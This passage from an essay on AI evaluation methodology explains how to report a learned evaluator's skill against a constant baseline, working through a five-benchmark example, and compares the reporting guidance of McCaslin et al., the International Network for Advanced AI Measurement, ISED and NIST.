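A careless report might open like this:

> Our evaluator beats the median baseline in 80% of cases (p = 0.006) and reduces prediction error by 16%.

The numbers are all correct, but the sentence suggests that 20 separate pieces of evidence support the evaluator. It also uses the most flattering of the three averages without naming it. The data support a more limited finding:

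> The evaluator had smaller errors than a constant prediction of 60% on four of five benchmarks and twice the constant's error on the fifth. Its geometric-mean skill was 8% (95% interval −70% to 51%, with benchmarks as the units). These results do not show whether it would beat the constant on a new benchmark.

The second version doesn't say that the evaluator has no skill. An interval that reaches 51% is compatible with a very useful evaluator.

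### What the report should state

Each item below could change how a reader understands the example:

- The baseline, and the information it used. If the median of the development cases had been 65% instead of 60%, the baseline's errors would have added up to 40 points and the evaluator's skill would have been −15%. A constant of 70%, the median of the five test scores, would have made it −31%, but nobody could have known that median in advance.
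- The loss. In squared error, the evaluator's skill by the ratio of totals is 41% instead of 16%, mostly because squaring makes the baseline's 20-point miss on A count for more.
- All the cases, with the rule for choosing them. A report without E could claim 28% skill and a perfect record.
- Both average skill and win rate, with the averaging method. A win rate of 80% conceals the doubled error on E, and a skill of 8% conceals the wins on the other four benchmarks.
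- The unit of independence, since it decides whether the p-value is 0.006 or 0.19.
- An interval. Without one, a skill of 8% looks like a small but established improvement.
- The number of evaluators and variants tried. If the builders had tried five variants without skill, and their results were independent, at least one would have won four or more benchmarks 65% of the time.
- Failed runs, and what replaced them. If the evaluator had crashed on E, dropping that benchmark would give a skill of 28% and filling in the baseline's error would give 25%. Both are better than the 16% it earned by answering.
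- The raw errors, with the actual scores beside them. From the table above, a reader can recalculate every skill score in this example and try another constant as the baseline.

The builders should choose the baseline, loss, averaging method and unit before they see the results. They can also write down which results would change their minds. For example, they might recommend the evaluator if the whole interval is above zero and abandon it if the upper limit is below 10%. The interval from −70% to 51% meets neither condition, so they would have to collect more data.

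### What published guidance covers

Most recent guidance is about measuring AI systems, not specifically about models that predict the measurements, but much of it still applies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts. *Best Practice* (2026) gives advice for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, published a shorter guide for the same network, *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The table compares the three with the list above.

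| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human baseline or another comparison point | Human or AI baseline, depending on the purpose | Not mentioned |
| Loss | Scoring method | Metric and method of aggregation | Metric and how to calculate it |
| All cases | Number of questions | Documented data splits, full logs | Description of the dataset |
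| Skill and win rate | Summary statistics such as the mean | Metrics that fit the objective | Not mentioned |
| Unit of independence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Similar questions |
| Interval | Yes, or another measure of uncertainty | Yes, or a standard error | Yes, for almost all evaluations |
| Variants tried | Results under other test conditions | Settings tried and discarded | Not mentioned |
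| Failed runs | Not mentioned | Reading their transcripts | Not mentioned |
| Raw errors | One example question and response | Keeping full logs | Not mentioned |

All three call for some measure of uncertainty, and so does the US standards agency, NIST. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralising from a benchmark, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (2026).

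Deciding what the interval should cover is harder. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval for its score on similar questions is 74% to 89%. If benchmark E had 100 questions, the same method would give a system's 65% score an interval of about 55% to 74%. This interval is worth reporting because the baseline's 5-point error on E could easily come from the choice of questions. But it doesn't show how the evaluator would do on a sixth benchmark.

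Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's two sources of variation: a model's random sampling of answers and the choice of test questions. A claim about an evaluator on new benchmarks must also account for the choice of benchmarks, which is the only source of variation in the constructed example. NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models does at least give the right principle, that evaluators should say which population they mean and disclose the assumptions behind their intervals.

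ISED also warns that a model with 87 correct answers may not be better than one with 83, because their intervals overlap. That is right for 100 questions, but overlap is a poor test when both models answer the same questions. With 830 and 870 correct out of 1,000, the intervals would still overlap slightly. Yet if the second model solved everything the first did and 40 more, it would clearly be better. For this reason, Shchur and colleagues print intervals only for differences between pairs of forecasting methods. A report on an evaluator likewise needs an interval for the evaluator's skill over the baseline, and separate intervals for the two average errors can't replace it.

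Guidance on baselines is mostly about human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe how the researchers recruited human participants and how those participants performed. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison point. A constant prediction would qualify, but so would a much weaker comparison. The network's document adds a useful requirement, that baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". In the constructed example, the report would need to state how many development cases produced the median of 60%, because a 5-point shift reverses the result.

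Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make a strong case for testing AI agents against trivial baselines in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty response to these as a success. Zhu and colleagues also applied their own checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found limitations in how all ten report results.

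Conference reviewers have more general instructions. Under the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines for evaluation papers, reviewers should judge statistical soundness, but a new method or metric doesn't have to beat a baseline to count as original. That is reasonable for originality, but a paper on a learned evaluator should still report the baseline's result. Reviewers should also reward authors who are open about limitations under these guidelines, which should make it easier to publish an interval from −70% to 51%.

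The network's document is the most thorough on variants. It recommends recording every setting tried and the reason for the final choice, and it calls tuning on the test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of a benchmark's questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. That split would be a bad one for dividing up whole benchmarks, because a researcher with ten would keep only two or three for the final test, and with three the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.125. The document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number usually matters more.

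That document doesn't cover the step from the errors to the headline, because interpretation of results is outside its scope. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the network's earlier discussions, does recommend headline findings that non-specialists can understand. But clarity isn't enough, since the careless headline above is also very easy to understand. The AIMS competition rules require teams that want to present their work to release their code and describe their data, method, results and limitations, and the organisers will rerun the method. But the rules have a similar gap, because they don't specifically require an interval or a count of the variants a team tried.

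### Does a full report cost too much?

Evaluators with small budgets can fairly complain about long checklists. The network's guide leaves open what they should prioritise and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

However, most of the items here take almost no effort. A constant baseline takes one line of code and no model runs. The three averages, the win counts and the interval come from errors the builders have already calculated. Counting variants and failures requires good records, which are much easier to keep during the work than to reconstruct afterwards.

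The builders can publish the errors without publishing the questions. An error table is compatible with ISED's recommendation to withhold a large part of a test set so that developers can't train on it. AIMS gives competition teams feedback in which each row has a score and anonymous labels for the system and the benchmark. A published error table could use the same format. Anonymous labels prevent readers from checking whether two benchmarks are related, so the builders should say which rows share questions or sources.

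Collecting enough benchmarks is the expensive part. Builders can save money during development by testing variants on a small set. Shchur and colleagues suggest this for their 100-task collection, which has a 20-task version that ranks methods in roughly the same order. Builders should keep the larger set for the final comparison. If they can't afford a larger set, they should make a smaller claim.

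### Can five benchmarks show anything?

Even with benchmarks as the units, five can be enough to detect a large, consistent improvement. The interval in the example is wide because the evaluator's results vary so much, with relative errors from 0.5 to 2. Suppose its errors on the five benchmarks had been 10, 5, 5.5, 6 and 3 points. The relative errors would then lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the skill would be 45% and the interval would run from 39% to 51%. The sign test would also pass, with a p-value of 1/32, or 0.03.

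An evaluator can't lose on any benchmark and still pass the sign test when there are only five, six or seven. With eight, it can lose on one, because seven or more wins have a p-value of 0.035. An evaluator with a true win rate of 80% needs about 16 benchmarks to have an 80% chance of passing.

Small average improvements are much harder to establish. If the average and spread of the logarithms stayed as they are in the example, the interval for 8% skill would not exclude zero until there were about 130 benchmarks. Few research groups could collect that many, so they may be unable to establish 8% skill on new benchmarks for an evaluator this erratic. Finding out why the evaluator fails on E would probably be better.

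An inconclusive study can still be useful. The builders can describe what happened on these five benchmarks, and a developer who uses only those five may not need more. Another group can add its own benchmarks to the table if the builders publish it and both groups use the same loss and baseline.

### One new benchmark or 180 new cases

Suppose the builders test 40 systems on each benchmark instead of four, and the errors stay equal within each benchmark. This adds 180 cases, and the evaluator wins 160 of the 200. The p-value by case falls below one in a trillion. But the evaluator has still won only four of the five benchmarks, so the p-value by benchmark stays at 0.19, and the proper interval still runs from −70% to 51%.

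Now suppose they go back to the original 20 cases and add one system on a sixth benchmark, with a relative error of 0.9. The interval narrows to between −46% and 43%, and the sign test's p-value falls to 0.11. So they learn more from this one case than from the 180. A very bad result there could have widened the interval instead, but then they would have learned that the evaluator is even less consistent than it seemed.

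In real data, systems on the same benchmark differ, so extra systems add some information, but the effective sample size is still limited. For example, if the results of any two systems on the same benchmark have a correlation of 0.6, five benchmarks give an effective sample size of at most about eight, however many systems the builders run.

This suggests that the original 20 runs would have been better used to test one system on each of 20 benchmarks. If the logarithms had the same average and spread as before, the interval would be about −16% to 27%. That is close to the interval the builders would have got by wrongly treating their 20 cases as independent.

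Setting up a new benchmark usually takes more work than running another system on an old one, so the design that takes the least work may use more than one system per benchmark. Adding systems is also the right choice when the claim is about new systems on the same benchmarks. A new benchmark helps much less if it is nearly a copy of an old one. Shchur and colleagues avoided reusing a dataset with several forecast horizons because the resulting tasks would be correlated and add little information. For an AI evaluator, a translated or slightly harder version of benchmark A would probably add about as little.
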